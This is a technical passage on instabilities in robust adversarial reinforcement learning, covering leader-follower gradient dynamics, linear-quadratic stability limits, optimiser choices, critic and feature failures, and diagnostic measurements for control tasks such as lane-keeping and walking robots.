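Let *x* be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, *u* the leader's steering correction and *w* the adversary's push. The next position is

$$x'=x+u+w,\qquad u=-kx,$$

and each step costs $x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2$. The leader minimises the total cost and the adversary maximises it, so γ² is the price the adversary pays for pushing. (This γ is not the discount factor.) Without pushes, each step multiplies *x* by 1 − *k*, so any gain between 0 and 2 brings the car back to the centre.

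If the adversary pushes with constant strength *w*, the car settles at *x* = *w*/*k*, where steering cancels the push. The leader's loss per step is then (1 + *k*²)(*w*/*k*)², which is 5*w*² when *k* = 0.5. If γ² is 4, the adversary's penalty is only 4*w*², so its net gain is *w*² per step, which grows as it pushes harder. The adversary therefore has no best response, and the leader's worst-case loss is infinite.

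For gains up to 1, a constant push is the most profitable attack, so the leader is safe if

$$\frac{1+k^2}{k^2}<\gamma^2.$$

With γ² = 4, this requires *k* above about 0.577. When *k* is above 1, the car overshoots the centre and the adversary does best by alternating left and right, which gives an upper limit of about 1.214. The equilibrium lies inside this range, at *k* ≈ 0.758, with the adversary pushing by about 0.19*x*. The game is therefore sound, and a run that starts at *k* = 0.5 fails because its initial value is below the lower limit.

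If the penalty on pushing is γ² = 2 or less, the failure is in the formulation instead, and the designer has to raise the penalty. The ratio on the left of the condition is never below 2, and gains above 1 do no better, so no linear gain satisfies the condition. At exactly 2, *k* = 1 keeps the cost finite, but only if the system has no random noise. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a general condition that yields the same threshold and, when there is noise, also rules out nonlinear controllers.

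The worst-case cost rises only modestly before the initialisation failure. From a starting distance of 1, it increases from 1.76 at the equilibrium to 2.31 as *k* falls to 0.577, and is infinite for smaller *k*. In ordinary control, the cost climbs toward infinity as the gain nears the edge of stability, so descending the cost moves the leader away from that edge. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, identify the lack of this barrier as the main obstacle to proving that robust training stays safe.

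### How alternating updates destabilise the system

*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) tested RARL's alternating scheme on linear-quadratic systems with exact gradients. Its main example also has one state and one gain per player, but without control the state grows by a factor of 2.7 per step.

One run started from a leader gain of −4.6, which stabilises the undisturbed system, and trained the adversary against it. The adversary drove the system unstable even with tiny update steps, because it had no best response. In the constant-push calculation, a push of size *w* adds about 3.64*w*² per time step to this leader's loss, but the adversary's penalty is only 2.07*w*², so the adversary always gains by pushing harder.

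Another run started from −6.6, where the worst-case cost is finite. After 100 updates, the adversary had found its best response. Zhang and colleagues then froze the adversary and trained the leader, and this time the leader destabilised the system. The objective subtracts the cost of the adversary's input from the leader's cost, and the frozen adversary's input is proportional to the state. By letting the state stay large, the leader could make the subtracted amount exceed the combined cost of the state and its own control. The leader's total cost then falls toward minus infinity as the system approaches the edge of stability.

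Zhang and colleagues avoid both failures by training the adversary to its best response before each small leader step. They prove that if the first gain has a finite worst-case cost and meets their robust stability condition, every later gain does too, provided the leader's step size is below an explicit bound. The gain converges to the equilibrium, with an error bound proportional to 1/*N* after *N* leader steps.

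Other update orders have no such proof. In simulations that started from robust gains, the players usually also converged when they took one step each, in turn or simultaneously. When the adversary took several steps per leader step, some runs failed despite starting from robust gains. Some runs that started from non-robust gains succeeded.

In the car problem, training can succeed from a bad start. In this example, γ² = 4, *k* = 0.5 and the adversary is not pushing at first. Both players use the natural policy gradient, which here is the gradient divided by the summed squared state, and the adversary's step size is 0.05. The system becomes unstable if the adversary's gain exceeds *k*.

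| Timescale ratio | Highest adversary gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | Converges to the equilibrium |
| 10 | 0.46 | Converges to the equilibrium |
| 50 | 0.65 | Unstable at the seventh update |

At the lower ratios of follower speed to leader speed, the leader reaches the safe range before the follower, which acts as the adversary, can exploit it. A faster follower usually gives the leader a more accurate gradient, but here it leaves the leader too little time to recover.

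A safer remedy is to correct the starting gain. Zhang and colleagues adjust it in small steps until the controller's H∞ norm falls below 1. This norm measures how strongly the controller amplifies disturbances relative to the penalty on them. With the starting gain of −4.6, this correction was enough for single-step updates to converge. Training without an adversary may also provide a good starting gain, but not always. In the car problem it gives *k* = 0.618, which is safe only if γ² is above about 3.62.

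Later work relaxes the need for exact gradients. The 2021 paper on derivative-free optimisation proves convergence from a finite number of sampled trajectories for tasks of fixed length. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) shows that small errors at each update, including those from stopping the adversary's training early, leave the controller close to the optimum. It also proves that the number of adversary updates per leader step need not grow during training. Both papers assume linear dynamics and a robust starting gain.

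No such proofs exist for walking robots, but the same danger does. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, observe that for systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable policy. The resulting falls also bias the training data. In the logs, episode length would drop soon after the adversary improves, and most recorded states would come from just before a fall.

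### A follower that falls behind

Training also fails, less visibly, when the follower is far from its best response. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on training humanoid robots, warns that the attacker in a zero-sum game may stop improving, so the robot's policy overfits to a weak opponent. To prevent this, it gives the attacker a separate reward for causing safety failures.

When the follower lags behind the leader, the training return rises smoothly, so the log can look better than that of a successful run. If the leader's return drops sharply when the follower continues training against a frozen leader, the follower was lagging.

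Li and colleagues calculate how much this lag can matter when the adversary falsifies observations. After *K* leader steps, their bound on the average squared gradient of the leader's worst-case return is

$$4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta L}{K}}+\frac{2L_{\theta\vartheta}^2\,\delta}{\mu}.$$

Here σ measures gradient noise, Δ is the initial gap to the best worst-case return, and *L* and $L_{\theta\vartheta}$ limit how quickly the gradients change. δ is the adversary's distance from its best response, and μ is the curvature of its objective. Taking four times as many steps halves the first term, but the second does not shrink with training. If the adversary's objective is ten times flatter, the same δ allows ten times as much error.

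The proof assumes smooth, bounded gradients with limited noise, a distribution of visited states that changes smoothly with the policies, and positive curvature μ around the adversary's solution. Even under these assumptions, training may end at one of the poor stopping points described earlier. The curvature assumption also rules out ties between neighbouring best responses, and it is not guaranteed to hold for neural networks.

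### Jumps between best responses

Suppose a policy parameter θ between 0 and 1 gives a return of θ if the adversary pushes left and 1 − θ if it pushes right. The leader's best worst-case choice is θ = 0.5, where both pushes give the same return. The gradient of the worst-case return is +1 just below that point and −1 just above it, so a leader with a fixed step size keeps jumping across the optimum.

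A learned adversary makes the jumps larger because it takes time to switch pushes. If the leader moves by 0.01 per update and the adversary needs 30 updates to learn the other push, the leader goes from 0.5 to 0.8 before turning back. The leader's return rises to 0.8 while the adversary still uses the old push, then falls to 0.2 when the adversary switches.

The log shows a slow climb, then a sudden drop when the adversary's usual action changes. The Stackelberg gradient does not help because the best response has no derivative at the tie. Smaller leader steps reduce the overshoot. Training against both adversaries at once also helps, since their gradients cancel at 0.5.

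### Momentum and adaptive step sizes

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous update to the current one. When a single network minimises a fixed loss, this averages out noise and speeds up progress. In a game, the opponent's parameters have changed since the earlier gradients were computed, so the average is partly out of date.

The game with payoffs *xy* and −*xy* shows the effect. With a small step size η and simultaneous updates, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η² without momentum, and by approximately

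$$1+\eta^2\,\frac{1+\beta}{(1-\beta)^3}$$

with it. At the common setting β = 0.9, the outward drift is 1,900 times as fast. Momentum also makes the effective step ten times larger, which would account for a factor of 100 on its own, so the outdated gradients contribute another factor of 19. Negative momentum of −0.5 reduces the drift to about 15 per cent of its original rate but does not reverse it. In the logs, momentum appears as growing swings in both players' returns. If it is the cause, the swings should grow more slowly when the designer lowers β and keeps η/(1 − β) fixed.

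Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each parameter's gradient by a running average of its size. If the follower's gradients are 100 times smaller than the leader's and both use the same learning rate, plain gradient steps move the follower 100 times more slowly, whereas Adam moves both at about the same speed. The ratio of the two learning rates alone is therefore a poor guide to the players' relative speeds.

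Adam's steps may also stay large while the gradients shrink. In the extreme case where every parameter moves a fixed distance in the direction of its gradient, the players in the *xy* game circle the equilibrium on a diamond-shaped path of nearly constant size. In training logs, this appears as steady oscillation with update sizes that do not shrink with the gradients.

### Noisy second derivatives

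Updates that divide by an estimate of the follower's curvature can fail suddenly after long stretches of normal training. If the true curvature is 1 and the estimates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, about 2.3 per cent of estimates are negative and reverse the leader's correction. About 2.2 per cent lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which makes the correction more than ten times too large. A run of 1,000 updates would contain roughly 22 such corrections.

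Using four times as many episodes per estimate would halve the standard deviation, so fewer than one estimate in 5,000 would fall below 0.1. The quantity to monitor is the size of the correction relative to the ordinary gradient. Isolated spikes in this quantity just before a drop in return suggest noisy curvature, especially if larger batches or more damping remove them. Regular swings in it suggest that the cause is momentum or the timescale ratio instead.

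### Single-loop and double-loop training

Double-loop training brings the follower close to its best response before each leader step. Single-loop training updates each player one step at a time. It takes less compute but is more likely to oscillate.

*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2023) studies a double-loop method in which the adversary chooses transition probabilities from a permitted set. Errors in the inner loop can make the leader cycle, so the method tightens the inner loop's tolerance at every leader step, multiplying it by at most the discount factor. The best policy found is within ε of the global optimum after a number of leader steps proportional to at most 1/ε⁴, so halving ε may take 16 times as many steps.

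This guarantee holds for finite sets of states and actions with exact gradients. The inner loop may also need many iterations, because the bound on their number grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, which shrinks by the discount factor at each leader step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the bound rises by 23 per cent per step and is about 38,000 times as large after 50 steps, though the actual number of iterations may be far lower. In tests on 50 random problems of each of three sizes, the error fell to zero. But Wang and colleagues compared their method only with policy gradient training that ignores the adversary, so the tests do not show that two loops are better than one.

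Single-loop methods now have guarantees too. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) has the players take single gradient steps in turn and adds a small regularisation term to one player's objective. The bound on the number of iterations needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error may take 64 times as many iterations. This bound applies to the best pair of policies found during training. The final pair is guaranteed to be good only if both players' objectives have strong curvature after a change of variables. The two bounds concern different games, so comparing them does not establish which kind of training is faster.

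*Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) avoids training a best response. Each iteration evaluates the current pair of policies and then solves a small matrix game in every state. The plain version can cycle, so Li adds a regularisation term that makes each matrix game's solution change smoothly, then gradually reduces the term so that the players end up solving the original game.

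The number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but the proof assumes finite states and actions and exact values. The constant can also be large. With two actions per player, a discount factor of 0.9 and an entropy regulariser, the theorem guarantees only a 0.056 per cent reduction in error per iteration, so a hundredfold reduction could take about 8,300 iterations.

Convergence proofs for neural network training still rely on simplified games. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves that a car and the adversary that generates dangerous traffic converge to a Nash equilibrium, but only in an idealised, regularised version of its game.

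In some games, single-loop training moves towards the wrong solution. Suppose the leader picks *x* between 0 and 1 to minimise *x*² + *y*, while the follower picks *y* between 0 and 1 − *x* to maximise the same expression. The follower picks *y* = 1 − *x*, so the leader's best choice is *x* = 0.5, with a loss of 0.75. A leader that treats *y* as fixed moves to *x* = 0 and gets a loss of 1.

Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald (2023) solve this kind of game with two loops in *Convex-Concave 0-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games*. The inner loop finds the follower's action and the Lagrange multiplier on the follower's constraint. The leader uses the multiplier to account for how changing *x* affects the follower's options. They prove that this method converges in polynomial time with noisy gradients, but only if the game is convex-concave.

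Double-loop training is therefore better when the leader's action changes what the follower may do, or when the starting policy is robust and simulation takes little compute. It can be worse when the starting policy is fragile, because the adversary has time to destabilise the system before the leader moves, as happens in the car problem.

### Extragradient and optimistic updates

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, corrects for the opponent's movement. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the new point, then return to the original point and apply those gradients. In the *xy* game with a step size of 0.1 and a starting distance of 1 from the equilibrium, 1,000 ordinary steps increase the distance to about 145, while 1,000 extragradient steps reduce it to about 0.007.

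*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that this benefit extends to the final policies in zero-sum games, which ordinary descent-ascent does not guarantee. This matters for neural networks because their weights cannot safely be averaged. However, the final policies converge more slowly than the average. *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) gives an error proportional to 1/√*T* after *T* steps for the final policies, compared with 1/*T* for the average. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many steps for the final policies, but only 10 times as many for the average.

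The main drawback is that each update needs a second batch of episodes. The optimistic gradient method avoids the second batch by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If the noise in successive gradients is independent, each update has five times the variance of one that uses only the current gradient.

Neither method corrects a badly chosen timescale ratio. In the earlier two-variable example comparing leader updates, extragradient stops the circling when the learning rates are equal, but it still diverges when the follower's learning rate is half the leader's.

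### Competitive mirror descent

Competitive methods calculate both players' steps together. Each player accounts for how the other's step will change its gradient, and a penalty keeps both steps short. In the *xy* game, these methods divide the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η² at each step, whatever the step size η, whereas extragradient diverges once η exceeds 1.

Mirror descent replaces the usual penalty on the squared length of each step with one that suits the permitted values. It is a natural choice for constrained games because it can keep probabilities positive and adding up to 1, or keep a Lagrange multiplier from becoming negative.

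At every update, these methods have to estimate mixed second derivatives from episodes and solve a linear system involving them. In a zero-sum game, the matrix to invert is the identity plus a positive semidefinite term, so near-zero curvature does not cause the huge corrections described above. But the calculation treats the players as moving at the same time, so it can miss a Stackelberg equilibrium that is not also a Nash equilibrium.

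### Langevin training

Langevin methods add random noise to every parameter update, so training produces a distribution over policies instead of settling on one. This can help when the game has no equilibrium in which each player uses a single policy, or when gradient steps cannot cross a valley in the objective.

The parameters cross a valley at a rate roughly proportional to exp(−depth/temperature), where temperature is the noise level. For a valley of depth 1, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 makes crossings about 150 times as frequent, but it also doubles the variance of the parameters around a good policy.

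The updates take little compute, but each player may need to sample many opponents to estimate its return against a whole distribution. Adding noise to ordinary descent-ascent is not enough, because in the *xy* game it makes the players drift further from the equilibrium.

The final distribution can also include unsafe policies. In the car problem with γ² = 4, suppose the trained gains are centred on the equilibrium value of 0.758 with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 3.5 per cent of them would be below 0.577, where the worst-case cost is infinite. A designer who deploys one sampled policy would need to check its robustness, because a good average over the distribution could hide an unsafe policy.

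## Training failures caused by critics and learned features

The linear-quadratic examples used exact gradients. In larger tasks, both players get their gradients from critics. Each critic relies on features, the numbers that the encoder (the network's earlier layers) computes from an observation. If the critics or the features are poor, a sound update rule can move the policies in the wrong direction even when the game has a good solution.

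A learning adversary makes the leader's critic harder to train because it changes both the data and the training targets. The targets change because the leader's future return depends on what the adversary does next, which the critic often cannot observe. Suppose the leader's expected return from some state was 10 against an earlier adversary but is only 4 against the current one. If 80 per cent of the stored data comes from the earlier adversary, a critic that fits the average predicts 8.8, so the leader keeps heading for a state that has become dangerous.

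Old data can easily dominate a player's stored experience. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train both players with soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past steps and reuses them. Each player can store a million steps but collects only about 500,000 in the whole run. The leader therefore never discards any steps, and by the end only about 0.5 per cent of its stored steps come from the latest iteration.

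The adversary also changes which states the critic is trained on. When Wu and colleagues sampled 50,000 training steps from a walking task under RARL, the walker had a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed in many of the states. A critic trained on such data has few examples of good walking to learn from.

### Disagreement between critics

SAC trains two critics for each player because a single critic tends to overestimate returns. The training target uses the lower of the two estimates for the next state. If the estimates are 10 and 6, using 6 instead of their mean of 8 lowers the target by 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 at a discount factor of 0.99.

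This caution is useful if the true value is close to 6, but if it is close to 8, the target is too low, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states, which are computed from later ones. A gap of 4 in every state would eventually lower the estimates by 1.98/(1 − 0.99) = 198. Such a gap would not normally last, because both critics train towards the same target, but an adversary that keeps producing unfamiliar states may make it recur.

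Taking the minimum of two value estimates can also make the players' estimates inconsistent. In a zero-sum game, the adversary's two estimates for the same situation might be −10 and −6, which makes the leader's 10 and 6. The adversary's target then uses −10 and the leader's uses 6, so the two values add up to −4 instead of zero, and each player underestimates its own prospects.

Wu and colleagues' method, RACER, adds a penalty when the two critics disagree. For estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$, the penalty is

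$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}\right],\qquad S=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|q_0|+|q_1|}{2}\right],$$

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The critics' loss includes this penalty multiplied by a weight λ. For estimates of 10 and 6, the penalty is 16/32 = 0.5. The target still uses the minimum, so the method keeps SAC's caution but tries to reduce the gap that makes it excessive.

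Under the formula, the penalty's relative influence depends on the scale of the rewards, although Wu and colleagues describe the penalty as approximately independent of that scale. Doubling both estimates doubles the penalty but quadruples the ordinary squared error, so the penalty's relative influence halves. Without the division by *S*, the penalty would also quadruple and its relative influence would stay the same.

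The recommended weight, λ = 0.0001, is also very small. At this weight, the penalty's pull on the 10-and-6 gap is about 160,000 times weaker than the pull from training both critics towards a common target. If the code follows the printed formula, the penalty probably has little effect.

The tests of different weights are inconclusive. Compared with no penalty, weights of 0.01 and 0.0001 raised the average robustness score on all four tasks, but the intermediate weight of 0.001 lowered it on all four. Each average comes from five seeds, and the differences are mostly smaller than the spread between seeds. On the walking task, the average score was 264 with the recommended weight and 214 with no penalty, with standard deviations of 46 and 48.

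Wu and colleagues measured disagreement directly by recording the absolute difference between the two critics throughout training. The gap was smaller and steadier with RACER than with QARL, the curriculum method that gradually makes the adversary more rational. RACER also had higher robustness scores. However, it gives the adversary a different reward, which may explain part of the improvement. Because both methods use an adversary, the comparison cannot show whether adversarial training increases disagreement. Running ordinary SAC on the same tasks would help answer that.

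### Feature drift and SCORER

A critic's estimates can change even when its final layer does not. If the final layer multiplies a single feature by 3, and the encoder changes that feature from 2 to 2.5 for some state, the estimate for that state rises from 6 to 7.5. The final layer then has to adjust, which changes the encoder's training signal, and the two can keep disturbing each other.

*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a leader-follower game inside a single learner. In its method, SCORER, the value network is the leader and the encoder is the follower, which learns faster, typically at two to five times the leader's rate. The follower cooperates with the leader, and none of the experiments includes an adversary, so they provide evidence about feature drift only in ordinary reinforcement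 learning.

The Bellman error is the training target minus the current estimate. The value network minimises the average squared error, while the encoder minimises the variance of the errors across a batch. Errors of 3, 3 and 3 have zero variance, and the value network can remove them by adding 3 to every estimate. Removing errors of −3, 0 and 3 requires features that distinguish the states.

SCORER's leader ignores how its update will change the encoder. This shortcut can fail in general-sum games but may do little harm here. The average squared error equals the variance of the error plus the square of the average error. At the encoder's best response, a small change in the features does not affect the variance. If the value network has also brought the average error to zero, the change does not affect the square of that average either. The term the leader ignores is then zero, at least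 while the targets stay fixed.

Martinez and colleagues compared SCORER with several standard methods that learn the value of each action, using networks of nearly the same size. The table gives final scores on four small arcade games, averaged over 30 seeds, first for the standard method and then with SCORER. Double DQN reuses stored data, while PQN does not.

| Game | Double DQN | PQN |
|---|---|---|
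| Asterix | 50.8 / 52.6 | 50.4 / 50.8 |
| Breakout | 36.5 / 64.4 | 70.0 / 71.2 |
| Freeway | 62.2 / 62.7 | 61.8 / 61.1 |
| Space Invaders | 116.7 / 146.7 | 137.7 / 141.9 |

The large gains occurred with Double DQN on two games, while PQN improved only slightly or not at all. On five full Atari games, adding SCORER to PQN helped on two and made no clear difference on the other three. In a four-room navigation task with limited vision, 97 per cent of SCORER runs reached near-perfect performance within a million steps, compared with none for R2D2, a standard method with memory. SCORER also converged on Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make value estimates diverge.

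Further tests suggest that the learning rates and the leader and follower roles both matter. An ordinary network performed better when its encoder had a higher learning rate, but SCORER did better still. Making the encoder the slow leader reduced performance well below that of the ordinary network. With an adversary, the encoder would have to adapt to a changing opponent as well as a changing value network, so the best ratio of learning rates might be different.

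### Loss of plasticity

A network trained for a long time can lose plasticity, the ability to change its predictions in response to new data. In a game, a critic that learned from a weak early adversary might then be unable to adjust to a stronger one.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity with a separate learning task. They take the network's current outputs, add a random offset between −1 and 1 to each, and train a copy of the network to match the new values. If *L* is the initial error and *L*′ is the error after a fixed number of steps, plasticity is

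$$\frac{L-L'}{L}.$$

With their offsets, the initial error averages about 0.5. A network that reduces it to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8.

One study trained SAC on three simulated walking and running tasks with random noise in the observations or actions. Most runs that failed to improve on the four-legged running task had critics that had lost nearly all their plasticity, and more observation noise made this outcome more common. On the easiest task, noise had the opposite effect, and runs with lower scores had slightly higher plasticity, so a drop in plasticity is not always harmful.

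The experiments also showed a faster kind of failure. On the four-legged task with the most observation noise, ordinary SAC's highest value estimates grew sharply, and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping value estimates stable matters more in these settings than preventing gradual plasticity loss.

Dormant units are a common sign of plasticity loss. Their output is close to zero for almost every input, so they receive almost no gradient and their weights hardly change. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the number of dormant units fell when the targets stayed fixed, and that changes in the inputs did not seem to be a major factor. If this also holds in adversarial training, the adversary may do more damage by moving the critic's targets than by producing new states.

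It is less clear whether dormant units cause plasticity loss. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims that true plasticity loss occurs only when units have both zero output and zero gradient. But *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that networks often lose plasticity without saturated units, and linked this to changes in the curvature of the training objective. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leaves open whether dormant units are a cause or a symptom.

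Feature rank measures how many independent directions the features use. Each singular value measures the strength of one direction. Martinez and colleagues count how many of the largest are needed to reach 99 per cent of the sum of all the singular values. If the singular values are 50, 49, 0.5 and 0.5, the effective rank is 2. A low rank could prevent a critic from distinguishing two states that differ only in what the adversary is about to do.

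On Breakout, ordinary DQN started with a rank of about 107 out of 128 and took about 40 million steps to reach 119. SCORER had a high rank from early in training, and its advantage over DQN in learning speed was largest during the same period. Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the higher rank caused the faster learning.

None of these plasticity and rank experiments used a learned adversary. *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) came closest, training a simulated drone to hover while the wind speed changed every two million steps. Dormant units increased in the standard policy network, and a penalty on large weights helped. But the wind followed a fixed schedule, whereas an adversary would respond to the drone's weaknesses. An adversary could move the targets more often or leave them nearly fixed after settling, so these results do not show how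 severe the loss of plasticity would be.

### Networks that set safety multipliers

A single Lagrange multiplier applies the same penalty coefficient in every state. To enforce a cost limit in each state separately, some methods train a network with weights $w$ that outputs a multiplier $\lambda_w(x)$ for each state $x$. This allows a high penalty near an obstacle and none on an empty road. However, all the multipliers depend on the same weights, so updating the multiplier for one state also changes the multipliers for other states.

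If the policy exceeds the limit by *v* at state *x*, a gradient step of size η changes the multiplier at another state *x*′ by approximately

$$\Delta\lambda(x')\approx\eta\,v\;\nabla_w\lambda_w(x)\cdot\nabla_w\lambda_w(x').$$

Suppose the multiplier network's gradients at *x* and *x*′ both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.9. A step that raises the multiplier by 1 at *x* also raises it by 0.9 at *x*′, even if *x*′ is safe. The multiplier at *x* tends to overshoot because it responds late to the policy, so the multiplier at *x*′ overshoots too, and the policy becomes too cautious at both states. When the violation at *x* disappears and the multiplier there falls, the network may also lower the multiplier at a neighbouring state that is still dangerous.

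*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and proposes a method called ALaM, which makes two changes. The first adds a quadratic penalty with weight ρ to the policy's loss. If *F*(*x*) is the amount by which the expected cost from state *x* exceeds its limit, the effective penalty weight becomes $\max(\lambda(x)+\rho F(x),0)$. With λ = 1, ρ = 2 and *F* = 0.3, it rises from 1 to 1.6 as soon as the violation occurs, before the multiplier network has changed. This is similar to the proportional term in the PID method.

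The second change trains the multiplier network to match a target for each state:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\{\lambda(x)+\rho F(x),\,0\}.$$

At a state on its limit, *F* is zero and the target equals the current multiplier. If an update for a neighbouring state wrongly raises this multiplier, the next regression step moves it back towards the target. Except where the target reaches zero, the first step goes in the same direction as the ordinary gradient update. The benefit therefore depends on taking several steps towards a fixed target. Zhang and colleagues use five steps per update.

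ALaM was tested on eight simulated tasks with five seeds each. An ordinary multiplier network oscillated strongly, while ALaM trained more smoothly and balanced return and cost better. Replacing ALaM's regression with ordinary gradient ascent made training oscillate more, which supports the paper's explanation. In an obstacle task, the ordinary network also gave nearly every state a high multiplier when the robot was moving fast, whereas ALaM still distinguished dangerous areas from safe ones.

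The convergence proof assumes that the network can represent every multiplier exactly, so it excludes the interference that ALaM is meant to fix. It also assumes that return is concave and cost is convex in the policy. The experiments have no adversary. A moving adversary could create a new hazard in one place while the network forgets an old one elsewhere, so ALaM would need a separate test in that setting.

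### Remedies and their risks

Smoothness penalties, such as ERNIE's penalty on policies, discourage a network from changing its output sharply when its input changes slightly. A similar penalty on a critic could limit how much a small push or sensor error changes the training target. But the true cost may change sharply at the edge of a road or a staircase. A smooth cost critic could underestimate danger on one side of the edge and overestimate it on the other, and a smooth multiplier network would spread penalties even further.

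Normalisation rescales the signals inside a network and is better suited to preventing runaway estimates. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that layer normalisation was mainly effective against value divergence and still allowed some plasticity loss. It can also slow learning over time. In networks whose output does not depend on the scale of their weights, larger weights produce smaller gradients, so *SingularClip* (2026) defines the effective learning rate as the set rate divided by the size of the weights. If the follower's weights double while the leader's stay the same size, the effective timescale ratio halves with no change to the set learning rates.

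Resets restore plasticity by giving a network new random weights. Bordne and Biedenkapp reset the policy, the critics and the optimiser's stored averages every 200,000 steps. With observation noise, resets alone did best overall, and their advantage over ordinary SAC grew as the noise increased. Adding layer normalisation to the resets made the results worse at every level of observation noise, so combining remedies does not always help. With action noise, the advantage over SAC did not grow, and resets with layer normalisation did better than resets alone.

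Resetting only the units that have stopped learning should disturb the policy less than a full reset. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes two methods that do this. ReDo resets units with little activity, and ReGraMa resets units with small gradients.

In an adversarial game, fully resetting the follower removes its best response, so the leader may train against a weak opponent until the follower recovers. Resetting the cost critic temporarily removes the leader's estimate of danger. As a precaution, the designer can freeze the leader while the reset network retrains. A reset leaves the stored data unchanged, so a new critic can relearn the same outdated average of 8.8 unless the designer discards old data or gives recent data more weight.

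Freezing the encoder stops feature drift completely. It works best when the encoder has already learned from states like those the adversary will produce, because no final layer can recover information that the features leave out. SCORER's slow-encoder version performed poorly, but that encoder started untrained, and a well-trained frozen one might do much better. If freezing the encoder stops a run from oscillating without reducing return, feature drift was probably part of the problem.

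### Measurements that reveal the failure

Returns alone do not show whether the critics or features caused a training failure. The following measurements can help identify the cause, especially if the designer records them just before and after each adversary update.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate minus the return in new episodes against the current adversary | The error jumps when the adversary changes and is slow to shrink | Needs many episodes |
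| Difference between the two critics, divided by their average size | It grows on recently visited states | Both critics can make the same error |
| Highest value estimate in a batch | It exceeds the highest possible return | Misses estimates that are too low |
| Plasticity on a separate learning task | It falls towards zero | A moderate drop may be harmless |
| Share of dormant units and size of gradients | Dormant units increase while gradients shrink | Gradients also shrink when training succeeds |
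| Feature rank on a fixed set of states | It drops, or stays low while returns are poor | Simple tasks may need few features |
| Change in features on the same states | Large changes come just before critic errors | Harmless if the final layer adjusts |
| Multipliers at safe states near a hazard | They rise and fall with the hazard's multiplier | A new adversary may make those states unsafe |

If the reward is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, no discounted return can exceed 100. A value estimate of 500 is therefore wrong whatever the adversary does, unless the method adds bonuses to the reward, such as SAC's entropy bonus.

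The fixed set of states should include some that recent adversaries have produced, because a network can keep a high feature rank on ordinary states while failing to distinguish dangerous ones. The designer should also compare the critic's error on recent data with its error on all stored data. If the overall error is low but the recent error is high, the critic is fitting data from earlier adversaries, and training on more recent data may help without changing the network.

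## Experiments that separate the sources of instability

Papers on robust training often report unstable runs and suggest causes without testing them. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), which compares methods for playing Atari games under attack, suggests that RADIAL was unstable because its batches were large (128 samples) and that WocaR was unstable partly because its batches were small (16). But SA-DQN, which the paper does not list among the unstable methods, also used batches of 16 or 32, so small batches cannot be the whole explanation. Training every method with every batch size would have shown how much batch size matters.

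The same approach works for the formulation, the optimiser and the representation. The designer first changes each one while holding the other two fixed, then changes them in combination.

### Solving a small version of the game

The formulation is easiest to test in a version of the task that a computer can solve exactly. For a highway merge, eight states could record roughly where the two cars are, and in each state the leader could brake, hold its speed or merge. The leader then has 3⁸ = 6,561 deterministic policies. Against each one, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so a standard algorithm can find the adversary's exact best response. The designer computes the leader's return against each best response and picks the policy with the highest return.

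If the best return is poor, or its cost is over the limit, the next step is to allow randomised policies, since randomising raised the leader's guaranteed payoff from 1 to 1.5 in the table with payoffs 3, 0, 1 and 2. If randomised policies also fail, the formulation is at fault, and a better optimiser or network will not help.

Listing every policy soon becomes impractical, because 20 states already allow about 3.5 billion. Value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate for every state and pair of actions, can handle larger games. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* bounds its error after a finite number of updates. Most earlier guarantees for general-sum games were local or needed strong assumptions, such as a follower that considers only its immediate reward. For continuous states, linear-quadratic control also has exact solutions.

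The main risk is that the small game leaves out whatever makes the full task hard. For example, if cars on the grid can stop instantly, a merge may look safe when real braking distances would make it unsafe. Adding positions and speeds in stages shows whether the solution gets worse as the game becomes more realistic.

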